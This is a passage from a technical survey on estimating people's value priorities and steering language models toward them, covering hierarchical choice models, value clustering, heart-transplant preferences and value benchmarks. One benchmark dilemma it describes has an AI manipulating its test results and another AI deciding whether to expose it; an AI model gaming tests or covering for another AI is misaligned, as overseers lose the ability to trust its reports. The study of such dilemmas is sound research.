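Researchers also disagree about how to use the results. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) argues that using dilemmas to verify a machine's ethics is a category mistake, because philosophers designed them for a different purpose, and that what people prefer doesn't establish what a car ought to do. *What should AI see?* warns that following the majority's intuitions could lead to systematic discrimination against vulnerable minorities. According to *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the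 experimenters reply that philosophers' traditional methods have often proved ineffective in practice. The objections apply to using the estimates as rules for cars, so a modeller can still use them to describe what participants chose.

### A hierarchical model of the Moral Machine data

One session gives only 13 answers per person, too few to estimate that person's weights reliably. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) therefore estimates each person's weights together with those of a group.

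They first describe each outcome by the characters it saves. The vector $\Theta$ counts the characters and records other facts, such as whether they are crossing on red. A table of zeros and ones, $A$, converts its 24 entries into 18 more abstract features, so that a female doctor counts under both "female" and "doctor". The person's weights $w$ then determine the value of the outcome and the probability of swerving:

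$$u(\Theta) = w^{\top} A\,\Theta, \qquad P(\text{swerve}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(\Theta_{\text{swerve}}) - u(\Theta_{\text{stay}}))}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with features of the survivors in place of value scores. The weights can be negative and don't have to add up to 1, so the model doesn't need a separate $\beta$. But the features aren't values in the usual sense. Someone might favour doctors because doctors save lives or because they have high status, and the weight for "doctor" doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

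The next equation connects the person to the group:

$$w_i \sim \text{Normal}(w^g, \Sigma^g).$$

It treats person $i$'s weights as a random draw from a bell curve centred on the group's average weights, $w^g$. The matrix $\Sigma^g$ describes how much group members differ in the weight they give each feature and which weights tend to go together. For example, if people who favour infants usually favour pregnant women too, a choice involving an infant helps to estimate both weights.

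The model estimates everything at once using Bayes' rule:

$$P(\mathbf{w}, w^g, \Sigma^g \mid \text{choices}) \;\propto\; \prod_{i,t} P(y_{i,t} \mid w_i)\; \prod_i P(w_i \mid w^g, \Sigma^g)\; P(w^g)\,P(\Sigma^g).$$

Here $y_{i,t}$ is person $i$'s choice in scenario $t$. The first product favours weights that explain the person's own choices, and the second favours weights that are common in the group. The last two terms are the assumptions made about the group before seeing any data.

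To test the model, Kim and colleagues drew samples of 4 to 128 people from 10,000 who had completed a session. They trained the model on each person's first eight choices and used it to predict the other five. They compared the model with three simpler benchmarks.

| Model | Weights apply to | Separate weights for each person | Learns from other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | Characters | No | Yes |
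| Benchmark 2 | Abstract features | No | Yes |
| Benchmark 3 | Abstract features | Yes | No |
| Hierarchical model | Abstract features | Yes | Yes |

Benchmark 3 didn't improve as the sample grew, because it doesn't use other people's choices. It also had to estimate 18 weights from eight answers, which are too few to determine them. The other three models improved with more people. Kim and colleagues attribute the hierarchical model's lead over benchmark 2 to its separate weights for each person, and its lead over benchmark 3 to its use of information from the group.

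This is good evidence for combining the two sources of information, but not for grouping people by country. The test treated each sample as one group, so it shows that other people's choices are useful, but not that choices by people from the same country are more useful than anyone else's.

Kim and colleagues also checked the model against response times, which they hadn't used to fit it. They found that 1,727 American respondents tended to answer faster when the model predicted their choice with more certainty. If the accountants behave similarly, Ada should take longer than Dan to choose between reporting and warning, because she is closer to indifferent. Response times could therefore help estimate weights from very few choices.

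The model assumes that features add up without interacting. Agrawal and colleagues tested this assumption on 15.2 million choices between two groups of pedestrians. On small samples, a choice model with 22 parameters did very well and a neural network with over 3,000 did poorly. On large samples the network overtook it, which suggested that the simpler model was missing something systematic. The researchers used the disagreements between the two models to find what was missing, and closed much of the gap by adding principles for cases where the two groups differed in a respect such as age or sex. A simple additive model is therefore a reasonable choice for data on one person, but a modeller with millions of choices should check it against a more flexible model.

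### When partial pooling helps

The hierarchical model is a form of partial pooling, and a single weight shows how it works. Suppose the average weight in a group is 1.0, and members' true weights vary around it with a variance of 0.25. One member's own choices suggest a weight of 2.0, but there are few of them, so this estimate has an error variance of 0.75. Partial pooling counts each figure by its reliability, which here is 1 divided by its variance:

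$$\hat{w} = \frac{1.0/0.25 + 2.0/0.75}{1/0.25 + 1/0.75} = \frac{6.67}{5.33} = 1.25.$$

The group average has three quarters of the weight in this estimate. If there were four times as many choices and they still suggested 2.0, the estimate would rise to 1.57. With sixteen times as many, it would reach 1.84.

Pooling greatly improves the estimates for most people in this group. If the true weights follow a bell curve, it reduces the average squared error from 0.75 to about 0.19. It increases the expected error only for the roughly one person in forty whose true weight is more than about 1.1 from the group's average.

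Pooling can make the estimates for those people much less accurate. If someone's true weight is 3.0, the pooled estimate will average only 1.5, and the expected squared error is about three times what it would be without pooling. A person with an exceptionally strong priority would appear fairly ordinary. A firm can reduce this risk by reporting how uncertain each estimate is and asking more questions of people whose answers look unusual.

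Pooling also misleads when a group consists of separate camps. Suppose half the members have a true weight of 0 and half have a weight of 2. The average is still 1.0, which nobody holds, and the variance is 1.0. Ordinary pooling would estimate our person's weight at 1.57. A model that included the two camps would give the person a probability of about 0.94 of being in the second camp and estimate the weight at 1.87.

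### Learning the value systems of a society

The 2025 and 2026 papers by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues look for such camps. They describe a society by a shared grounding and a few clusters of people, each with its own value weights. The data consist of two kinds of comparison between options: which one serves a particular value better, and which one the person prefers overall. The 2025 method has four steps:

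1. Learn a shared grounding. One neural network for each value finds scores that reproduce people's answers about that value.
2. Assign each person to the cluster whose weights best reproduce that person's overall preferences.
3. Fit the weights of each cluster to its members' preferences, and adjust the grounding at the same time.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. Occasionally add or remove a cluster, or change the numbers at random, in case the method has settled on a poor solution.

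The method prioritises fitting the grounding to the single-value answers. If the fit falls below the best level reached so far, the method increases the penalty for getting those answers wrong.

Finishing the grounding before estimating any weights can fail, as an example from Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues shows. Option A is best on the first value and worst on the second, B is the reverse, and C is in between on both. A person prefers A to B and B to C. Suppose A scores 1 and 0 on the two values, B scores 0 and 1, and C scores 0.3 on both. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 then produce the person's order, with totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. If C scores 0.3 and 0.7 instead, no weights produce this order, because preferring A to B requires the first weight to be larger than the second, and preferring B to C requires it to be smaller. Both sets of scores fit the single-value answers perfectly, so the overall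 preferences are needed to tell which set is usable.

The drawback is that people's overall preferences then influence what the values mean in the model. If the grounding is too flexible, the learned meaning of a value can include unrelated preferences.

### Measuring the quality of the clusters

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use three measures, all based on the share of comparisons on which two rankings disagree:

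- *Coherence* is the share of people's single-value answers that the shared grounding reproduces.
- *Representativeness* is the share of each person's overall preferences that their cluster's weights reproduce, averaged over everyone.
- *Conciseness* is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar clusters disagree. If it is zero, at least two clusters rank the options identically, and one of them is redundant.

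The accountants show how the last two conflict. Ada ranks reporting first, then the warning, then silence. Ben ranks the warning first, then silence, then reporting. Cleo and Dan both rank the warning first, then reporting, then silence.

| Clusters | Representativeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone together, with Dan's weights | 0.83 | Undefined |
| Ada; the others, with Dan's weights | 0.92 | 0.33 |
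| Ada; Ben; Cleo and Dan | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Each person separately | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Three clusters are enough to reproduce everybody's preferences. But people in the same cluster can have different priorities. Cleo and Dan share a cluster, for example, although Cleo puts liberty first and Dan puts fairness first.

The 2025 paper applies the method to 388 train travellers in Switzerland, who each made nine choices between two routes that differed in how well they served three values: saving time, saving money and comfort. A single set of weights for everybody reached a representativeness of 0.807, and three clusters raised it to 0.845. About 262 travellers were in a cluster that gave most weight to comfort, 88 in one that favoured time, and 38 in one that favoured cost. The clusters are more believable because they correspond to differences in trip purpose, which the method had no information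 about. Business travellers were more than twice as common in the time cluster as in the whole sample, and shoppers were almost twice as common in the cost cluster.

Other results are less encouraging. With a single cluster, comfort received a weight of 0.99. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that this happened because they had left comfort undefined in 28% of the comparisons, so the model could use it to explain almost anything. They also trained one network on everybody's choices without using values, and it fitted those choices better than three value systems did, with a representativeness of 0.964. Some of the apparent differences between clusters may come from reducing complicated preferences to three weights.

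The 2026 paper extends the method to sequences of actions and tests it in two simulations. In one, firefighters balance following professional practice against saving lives at all costs. In the other, a car balances reaching its destination against safety and comfort.

| Test | Simulated people | Value systems they had | Clusters found | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters | 15 | 5 | 4 or 5 | 0.968 |
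| Car | 28 | 14 | 4 to 6 | 0.908 |

These figures are for comparisons that the method hadn't trained on, and they beat an existing algorithm's scores of 0.922 and 0.890. But all the people were simulated, and their preferences followed the weighted form that the method assumes. Each also supplied hundreds of comparisons before the interactive training began, and few real people would answer that many. The clusters were similar too, with the closest two disagreeing on only about 5% of comparisons in the firefighter test, so putting someone in a neighbouring cluster would have reduced accuracy only slightly.

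The firefighter test also shows that reproducing people's preferences isn't enough to produce good behaviour. The earlier, non-interactive method had a representativeness of 0.915, but firefighters trained on the rewards it learned scored 0 on a combined measure of performance on both values. A system trained on the true rewards scored 40.5. The new method scored 38.8 because it keeps collecting people's judgements of its current behaviour, which exposes errors that the original comparisons missed.

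### Testing the shared grounding

Neither paper tests whether real people share a grounding. The researchers wrote the definitions of time, cost and comfort for the train study, so the study's perfect coherence of 1.000 shows only that the networks learned those definitions. In the simulations, everybody had the same grounding by design. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that the assumption of a shared grounding may fail in some cases, such as multicultural societies.

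If it fails, the method can put people in the wrong cluster. The person with Ada's weights but a loyalty score of 0.9 for the private warning ranks the options as Cleo and Dan do, so the method would group this person with them instead of with Ada.

A firm could test the assumption by asking its staff which option is more loyal, separately from which they prefer. It would set aside some of the answers and test whether one shared grounding or a separate grounding for each department predicts them better. It should also calculate coherence for each department, because overall coherence can be high even when a minority consistently disagrees. If 90% of the staff agreed on every comparison and the other 10% always gave the opposite answer, a grounding that followed the majority would still have an overall coherence of 0.90.

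### Learning from real people: heart transplants

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) report a test in which they asked real people about the priorities of the American system for allocating donor hearts. Participants compared the results of two whole systems, rather than choosing which of two patients should come first, as in most earlier studies. The results covered six measures, including years of life gained, survival on the waiting list, transplant rates for two disadvantaged groups, and the distance hearts travel.

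After each answer, the method rules out some combinations of weights and chooses the next question to try to split the remaining ones near the middle. Asking the accountants about reporting and silence first follows the same principle. After up to 30 questions, a second stage narrows the estimate to a chosen precision. In simulations, the combined method was also less sensitive to inconsistent answers than a competing method that needed about as many questions.

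The 26 people who finished answered between 17 and 74 questions, about 40 on average. They then answered ten more, chosen at random, to test the estimates. The individual weights correctly predicted 75.8% of these answers, or 80.0% excluding pairs the person had called too close to decide. Most errors were on close pairs, as expected under the Bradley–Terry model.

Thirteen participants also explained their choices in writing, which allowed a test of whether a language model could predict their answers better than six weights. The weights predicted 82.3% of these people's answers, and the best language model, which had both their earlier answers and their explanations, predicted 79.2%. The gap is only about four answers out of 130, so it doesn't show that the weights are better, but the result suggests that the language models could find little in the explanations that the weights didn't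 already capture.

The participants came from academic communities, and the study left out everyone who stopped early. The results therefore don't represent patients, donors' families or the public.

| Result of the system | Average weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Transplant rate | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate, biologically disadvantaged patients | 0.10 | 0.16 |
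| Transplant rate, socio-economically disadvantaged patients | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Distance travelled | 0.04 | 0.04 |

For biologically disadvantaged patients, who are harder to match with a donor, the standard deviation of participants' weights is larger than the average. Weights can't be negative, so most participants gave these patients little weight and a few gave them a lot. With so few answers per person, partial pooling could easily hide that minority.

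Zilberstein and colleagues then used the average weights to train an allocation policy. In a simulation based on real records from 2019, the policy achieved 95% of the score possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the existing American rules. The policy had an advantage over the existing rules because it was trained to satisfy the weights used in the score. A simple rule that gave each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years of life reached 92%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on measuring all six weights precisely.

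## Getting a language model to follow a given ordering

Once the accounting firm has estimated its employees' priorities, it could give those priorities to a language model and have it advise each employee. A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Its training leaves it favouring some values over others, and the firm needs to know this default ordering first. Otherwise, when the model advises Ada to report her friend, the firm can't tell whether Ada's priorities affected the advice.

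### Finding the default ordering

Researchers find a model's default ordering of values much as they would a person's. They write cases in which values conflict, record which action the model picks, and fit a ranking to its choices.

Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for more than 20 models in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* They expanded 1,040 short questions about AI risk into detailed dilemmas and used 3,000 of those dilemmas. In one, an AI system discovers that another AI has manipulated its test results, but exposing this would halt trials that are helping terminally ill patients. A separate model labelled each action with the values it serves, from a list of 16 based on principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. If the tested model exposes the manipulation, that counts as a win for truthfulness over protection.

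Chiu and colleagues turned the wins into Elo ratings, which chess players use. On the usual chess scale, the probability that value $v$ wins a conflict with value $u$ is

$$P(v \succ u) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_v - R_u)/400}},$$

where $R_v$ and $R_u$ are the two ratings. This is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale. A value rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their conflicts.

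Every developer's flagship model ranked privacy first or second, and creativity, adaptability and learning came near the bottom. The rank of care varied widely. It was in the top three for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3, but 10th and 11th for GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The orderings also depended on who was affected. Across ten models, justice ranked 6.9 places higher on average when the dilemma affected humans than when it affected other AI systems.

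These rankings depend on the grounding, which here means the labels for which values each action serves. An action can serve several values, and when it is chosen, each of them gets a win, regardless of which one determined the choice. If the same actions often serve both privacy and truthfulness, some of privacy's wins may be due to truthfulness.

*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 newer models as agents that used software tools to carry out tasks instead of answering questions. Each of the 4,335 tasks contained a hidden conflict between two values. A language model scored everything the agent did for how well it served each value, and Dong and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry ranking to the comparisons.

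Among the moral foundations, care or loyalty ranked first for 11 of the 14 models, and authority or purity ranked last for ten. Loyalty averaged 8.01 and fairness 6.11. An agent with this default might favour Ben's priorities over Ada's, although loyalty in these tasks needn't mean loyalty to a friend.

Privacy is a clearer example of how a shared label can mislead. It ranked first or second in the earlier dilemmas, but last or second to last for all 14 models in an inventory of everyday life values. The models and tasks differed, and the meaning of the word probably did too. The developers' principles are largely about protecting people's data, whereas an inventory of life values covers what people want for themselves.

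An agent's ordering also depends on its *harness*, the software that connects the model to its tools and manages each step. When Dong and colleagues moved Claude Sonnet 4.6 from a basic harness to one called OpenClaw, conformity rose from seventh to second among Schwartz's ten values. Across three models and four harnesses, 74% of the value scores moved by more than 1.0 point. Dong and colleagues compare this with differences of 0.33 to 1.25 between models, but those are differences in averages over a whole inventory, which vary less than scores for single values, so the comparison exaggerates the harness's effect.

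Random conflicts between values can help find the cases where the choice of model matters most. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) paired values from a list of more than 3,000, generated over 410,000 scenarios, and looked for the ones where leading models responded differently. The firm could do this on a small scale by running its own cases through several models and having staff review those where the advice differs.

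### Stated and chosen values

A model's answers about which values it puts first can differ from its choices in dilemmas, although asking is much quicker. Chiu and colleagues compared the two for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using questions such as which of two values is more important to uphold. They measured agreement with *Spearman's rank correlation*, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The results were −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked and first in the dilemmas.

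With only 16 values, neither correlation differs reliably from zero, so the stated rankings were uninformative about the chosen ones rather than the reverse of them. The choices were also more consistent than the statements. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement, Claude's choices scored 0.762 across five kinds of setting, and its statements scored 0.550 across five ways of asking.

The size of this gap depends on which answers the researchers allow. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, repeated the comparison with 24 models and allowed the answers "equal preference" and "depends". When only the questions about stated values offered these options, the two rankings became much more alike. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Forced answers to near-ties are mostly noise, and dropping them leaves the comparisons where the model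 has a clear preference.

When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. Some models gave so few definite answers that there was hardly anything to rank. A model's behaviour may therefore not support a full ordering of 16 values, and the same may be true of a person who can't rank fairness against loyalty.

Questionnaires written for people have a similar problem. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, a 40-item Schwartz questionnaire and then scenarios that set opposing values against each other. From the questionnaire to the scenarios, tradition and benevolence rose in all ten models, while conformity and power fell in nine. When the models were prompted to make an immediate, high-stakes choice, security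 rose and hedonism fell in all ten.

Even the choices in these scenarios are mostly hypothetical, because the model only describes what to do. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) used a stricter test by making 20 models perform the tasks they chose. The models picked the short version of a task more often when it was tedious than when it was creative. The closest equivalent for the firm would be to have the model handle practice expense claims in the harness it will use.

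### Three targets

"Following people's values" can mean three different things, and a model can do one of them well and another badly:

- *Steerable pluralism* means following one stated ordering, such as Ada's.
- *Distributional pluralism* means giving each answer as often as a population does.
- *Overton pluralism* means presenting several reasonable answers together. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society considers acceptable.

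Suppose the firm has 100 accountants. The 70 with Dan's weights would warn the friend, and the 30 with Ada's would report. The table shows how four models would do.

| What the model does | Advice that fits the person | Warn/report split with no profile | Presents both options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies each person's weights, and advises a warning if it has none | 100% | 100/0 | No |
| Ignores weights and advises a warning at random 70% of the time | 58% | 70/30 | No |
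| Ignores weights and always advises a warning | 70% | 100/0 | No |
| Explains both options and recommends neither | None given | None given | Yes |

The random model matches the population exactly but gives the wrong advice to 42% of people (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7), which is worse than always advising a warning. The model that applies each person's weights gives everyone the right advice, but without profiles the firm couldn't use it to predict how the staff would vote.

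A model that follows individual orderings can also reproduce the population's answers if it is given 70 profiles like Dan's and 30 like Ada's. This doesn't work in reverse, because knowing that 30% of people would report doesn't reveal which people they are.

### Naming a country or group

The simplest way to steer a model is to describe the person or place in the prompt, for example with "This interaction takes place in Thailand". The model computes the probability of each next word from all the text so far, so naming the country makes words associated with it in the training text more likely. The prompt does not permanently change the model.

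In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) measured the effect with 9,261 scenarios about documented social norms in 75 countries, such as whether a host opens a gift immediately. They tested three models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. The table shows the share of responses that fitted the documented norm.

| Model | Free advice, no country | Free advice, country named | Two options, country named |
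|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% | 58.2% | 75.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40.4% | 63.2% | 83.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 51.9% | 74.5% | 87.3% |

Naming the country helped every model, but tests that had the models choose between two options greatly overstated how well they gave advice. When no country was named, the models' open-ended advice fitted the norms of five English-speaking countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of other countries. Naming the country reduced the gap to 7 to 9 points.

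Naming a value as well as the country raised the share by another 8 to 13 points. The value indicates what matters in the situation, and the country indicates what people there usually do about it. But the test uses one documented norm as the right answer for a whole country, so a model can score well by repeating the stereotype.

The models also followed false descriptions. When the prompt named the country but gave the opposite of its real norm, the share of fitting advice fell to 17.6% for Llama, 16.2% for Gemma and 42.9% for Qwen. Llama still retained information about the real norm. When Arif and colleagues blocked the false sentence inside the model, the share rose to 58.0%, about the same as without that sentence in the prompt. A model might well follow a mistaken value profile just as readily, so the firm should let employees see and correct theirs.

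Telling the model a person's demographic group does even less to match its advice to that person's priorities. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, added people's age, gender, politics and ethnicity to the prompt. The average rank correlation between a person's values and those in the model's advice was 0.133, compared with 0.131 when the model had no information about the person. This fits the survey evidence that demographic groups predict individuals' values poorly.

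### Giving the model a value profile

A *value profile* describes a person's or group's priorities directly, in numbers or words. The obvious approach is to put the whole profile in the prompt, but Poole and Jahanbakhsh got better results by including only the part that bears on the question. Their method has four steps:

1. The person fills in the 57-item Schwartz questionnaire, which gives a centred score $u_v$ for each of 19 values.
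2. A language model reads the question and gives each value a relevance score $r_v$ of 0, 0.5 or 1.
3. The program multiplies the two, $s_v = u_v \times r_v$, and picks the two values with the highest results.
4. The prompt defines those two values and asks for advice that fits them. It also names up to two relevant values that the person rates below their own average, and asks the model to give them less priority.

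Suppose an employee has centred scores of +1.0 for loyalty, +0.4 for liberty and −0.8 for fairness. If loyalty and fairness are fully relevant to the expenses case and liberty is half relevant, multiplying each score by its relevance gives 1.0 for loyalty, 0.2 for liberty and −0.8 for fairness. The prompt would include an instruction to favour loyalty and liberty and play down fairness. A value the employee cares about even more, such as stimulation, would have no effect if it were irrelevant to the case.

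Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested this on scenarios in which values conflict, using 152 real profiles chosen for variety from those of 959 Americans. They collected 20,064 pieces of advice from Llama-3.1-8B for each method that used information about the person, and 1,320 from the model without that information. A second language model rated how strongly each piece of advice expressed each relevant value, and a third scored its logic from 1 to 5.

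| Method | Rank correlation with the person's values | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the person | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Demographic description | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| Full profile of 19 values | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Relevant values only | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Relevant values, plus changed activations | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| Relevant values, plus training | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Selecting the relevant values worked better than giving the full profile, including for a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (0.354 against 0.214). The improvement was less obvious to human readers. In a separate check, 51 people rated on a six-point scale how strongly answers expressed particular values. Prompting with the relevant values raised the average rating of the targeted values from 4.44 to 4.62. The check didn't cover the two strongest methods, so their scores for value expression come only from the language model's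 ratings.

The methods also worked better for some people than for others. With the best method, the correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.61 depending on which value a person put first, and it was lowest for people who prioritised power, achievement and similar values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that these priorities conflict with the model's cautious, helpful default behaviour.

Other experiments also suggest that long orderings are hard to impose. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own stated ranking of 16 values into its instructions, and its choices often matched that ranking less well afterwards. They cite a 2025 study by Andy Liu and colleagues, who developed ConflictScope, a method for generating value conflicts. In that study, instructions improved the match by about 23% for a set of three values, but by only about 4% for a set of six.

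Getting a model to put a single value first is much easier. Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to act as someone governed by one supreme principle, and the chosen value came first in all 20 tests. But a supreme principle works like a lexical ordering, so a model given loyalty as the principle should advise Ben to stay silent, even though his weights favour speaking up. Even a complete ranking in the prompt couldn't distinguish Ada from Dan.

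Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, therefore set a target strength for each value as well as naming it. For a question $x$, target values $a_i$ and target strengths $\lambda_i$, a model is steerable in their sense if its answer $y$ satisfies

$$I(y \mid x, a_i) \approx \lambda_i \quad \text{for every } i,$$

where $I$ measures how strongly the answer expresses the value. They tested ten models and found that the response to a requested strength was lopsided, and that a strong target tended to dominate when they combined several values. Doubling the number in the prompt therefore can't be relied on to double a value's influence. Profiles still helped to predict people's survey answers. For one model, Phi-4, accuracy on questions grouped by religion rose from 44.5% to 57.4%.

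Where the instructions go also matters. Dong and colleagues gave three agents a new ordering of the five moral foundations, chosen to be as different as possible from each agent's default. With an ordinary prompt, the agents put an average of 1.3 of the five in exactly the right place, compared with an average of one for a random ordering. With a *skill*, a packaged set of instructions built into the harness, they averaged 3.7, and GPT-5.4 reproduced its whole target ordering.

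That result is promising but probably overstates the benefit of skills. It covers only three models, with one ordering each. It also compares skills in whichever harness worked best for each model with prompts in the basic harness, so some of the improvement could come from the harness.

### Training on survey or preference data

Training changes the model's parameters, so the new behaviour doesn't depend on a prompt. With survey data, the usual aim is to match a population's answers. For each question, the program compares the share of people who chose each option, $P$, with the probability the model gives that option, $Q$. It then adjusts the parameters to reduce the *cross-entropy*:

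$$L = -\sum_{x}\sum_{v} P(v \mid x)\,\log Q(v \mid x),$$

where $x$ is a question and $v$ one of its options. The sum is smallest when the two distributions match. For the firm's split of 70 to 30, a model that gives "warn" a probability of 0.70 has a loss of 0.61. A model that gives it 0.99 has a loss of 1.39, because it almost rules out an answer that 30 people would give.

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small model, Llama-3.2 1B, on American opinion polls. Before training, the model's answers would have had to move an average of 0.22 along the scale to match the public's. After training, that distance was 0.13 on new questions.

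A much simpler correction, adjusting the model's temperature, reduced the distance to 0.17. This adjustment spreads the model's probabilities more evenly without changing which option it favours, so more than half of the improvement may have come from making the model less certain instead of teaching it what Americans think. The test also covered the American public as a whole, so it doesn't show that the model could match particular groups.

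With preference data, the language model learns from pairs of answers. Poole and Jahanbakhsh paired an answer that strongly expresses a value with one that doesn't, then used *direct preference optimisation*. This method applies the Bradley–Terry model to each pair, scoring an answer by how much more likely the trained model is to produce it than the original model was. Training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's. To save computation, they kept the original parameters fixed and trained a small add-on (a LoRA adapter) for each value.

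When an employee asks a question, the program switches on the adapters for that person's two selected values. The adapters alone reached a rank correlation of 0.377, hardly better than prompting with the relevant values. Combining the adapters with prompting reached 0.522, so each seems to add something the other lacks. The logic score fell to 3.41, but human readers gave a sample of the same answers 3.88, so the language model may have scored them too low.

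Training can also teach a model when not to rely on its prompt. Arif and colleagues trained their models on examples that included false norms, and the share of correct responses to false norms rose to between 85% and 93%. The improvement carried over to countries that weren't in the training data, but the models became slightly worse at using true norms.

### Changing internal activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. *Activation steering* changes these numbers while the model writes, without changing its parameters:

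1. Collect pairs of texts in which one strongly expresses a value and the other doesn't.
2. Run both through the model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average activations of one set from those of the other, which gives a direction associated with the value.
4. Add a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model writes its answer.

In symbols, if $h$ is the list of activations at one layer, $d_v$ the direction for value $v$ and $\lambda$ the strength, the new activations are

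$$\hat{h} = h + \lambda\, d_v.$$

The firm can't use Ben's weights of 0.60 for loyalty, 0.25 for liberty and 0.15 for fairness directly as strengths, because the effect of a given strength depends on the length of the direction and how sensitive the model is to it. This is the scale problem again, and the firm would have to measure how much each direction changes the advice before it could turn weights into strengths.

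Adding several directions at once can also make them interfere with each other. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used only two because more diluted the effect and made the writing less coherent. *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by steering towards one value at a time. It selects six relevant values from a list of 31 and has the model write a separate comment for each. A small classifier sets the steering for each comment to the weakest strength that still expresses the value. Another language model then combines the comments differently for each of the three targets.

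The table compares VISPA with Ethos, an earlier method that prompts a model to play different characters. Both used Llama 2 13B on general questions.

| Target | Measure | Ethos | VISPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several reasonable answers | Values covered (higher is better) | 30.03% | 30.34% |
| One stated ordering or viewpoint | Accuracy (higher is better) | 37.70% | 37.34% |
| A population's answers | Distance (lower is better) | 0.38 | 0.25 |

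VISPA is clearly better at matching a population but no better at the other two tasks. On health questions it improved coverage from 23.11% to 35.86% with Llama 2 7B, but Ethos still had higher coverage with both Qwen models. A firm that chose a method by a single "pluralism" score would miss these differences.

Activation steering requires access to the model's internal activations, so it cannot be used on models available only through a company's service. VISPA partly avoids this limit, because one of these models can still combine comments written by an open model.

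### How failure shows

A model can mention the right value and still rank it wrongly. It might tell Ben, "Loyalty to your friend matters a great deal, but the rules have to come first, so report it." A test that only checks whether the answer mentions loyalty would accept this advice. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's human check, even values irrelevant to the scenario scored an average of 3.2 out of 6, so readers can find some trace of most values in ordinary advice. A better test checks which option the advice recommends.

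Language models' ratings can be unstable. In VALUEFLOW, Kim and colleagues had several language models rate how far texts supported or opposed a value. For 48% of the texts, the models disagreed about whether the text was for or against the value. The figure fell to 29% when the models compared texts with each other instead. A firm that uses a language model as a judge should therefore ask it which of two answers is more loyal instead of asking it to rate the loyalty of each.

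A model can also fail by producing too little variety within a group. In the North and South example, a model that always answered as the average Southerner would get the average weight for loyalty exactly right but leave out the 16% of Southerners whose weight is below 0.25. The simulated participants in Re3Culture varied too little. Jo cites similar narrowing in political opinions, creative writing and computer code, particularly after training on human feedback.

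Success in one setting may also not carry over to another. Jo found that training on one political topic helped with another only if people's opinions on the two were related. Training the model to match answers from the game show *Family Feud* damaged its creative writing, an unrelated skill.

### Are cultural tests reliable?

If a model's answers change with the wording of the question, a test may measure the wording more than the model. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined this in five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested three assumptions behind cultural surveys of models.

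The first experiment tested the stability of the models' answers to 180 opinion questions. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for an option's number instead of its text, often changed the answers by more than the typical difference between countries (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1). In another experiment, the models chose between job application letters that expressed opposite cultural values. When the models were asked for reasons before giving a rating, their average preference between long-term and short-term orientation shifted by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1.

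They then tested whether agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others. Grouping countries by one or two of Hofstede's six cultural dimensions matched the grouping by all six little better than chance. The human data showed the same pattern, so this is a reason to test many topics rather than a fault particular to language models.

When the models were asked to answer as people from 15 countries would, their answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as different countries' answers were from each other. A prompt that a program had optimised with real examples reduced this ratio to 1.94.

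That comparison may be unfair to the models. A country's typical answer is an average over many people and tends to fall near the middle of the scale, whereas a model picks one option. If 70% of people answer 1 and 30% answer 0, the average is 0.7, and every individual's answer is at least 0.3 away from it. A fairer test would also measure how far individual citizens' answers are from their own country's average.

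Khan and colleagues also re-examined a 2025 study by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, who reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others. The model again showed a hierarchy when it had to favour one country, but when it could answer "no preference", it did so in every comparison, so all 11 countries received the same score. Khan and colleagues conclude that such preferences largely result from how researchers ask the question.

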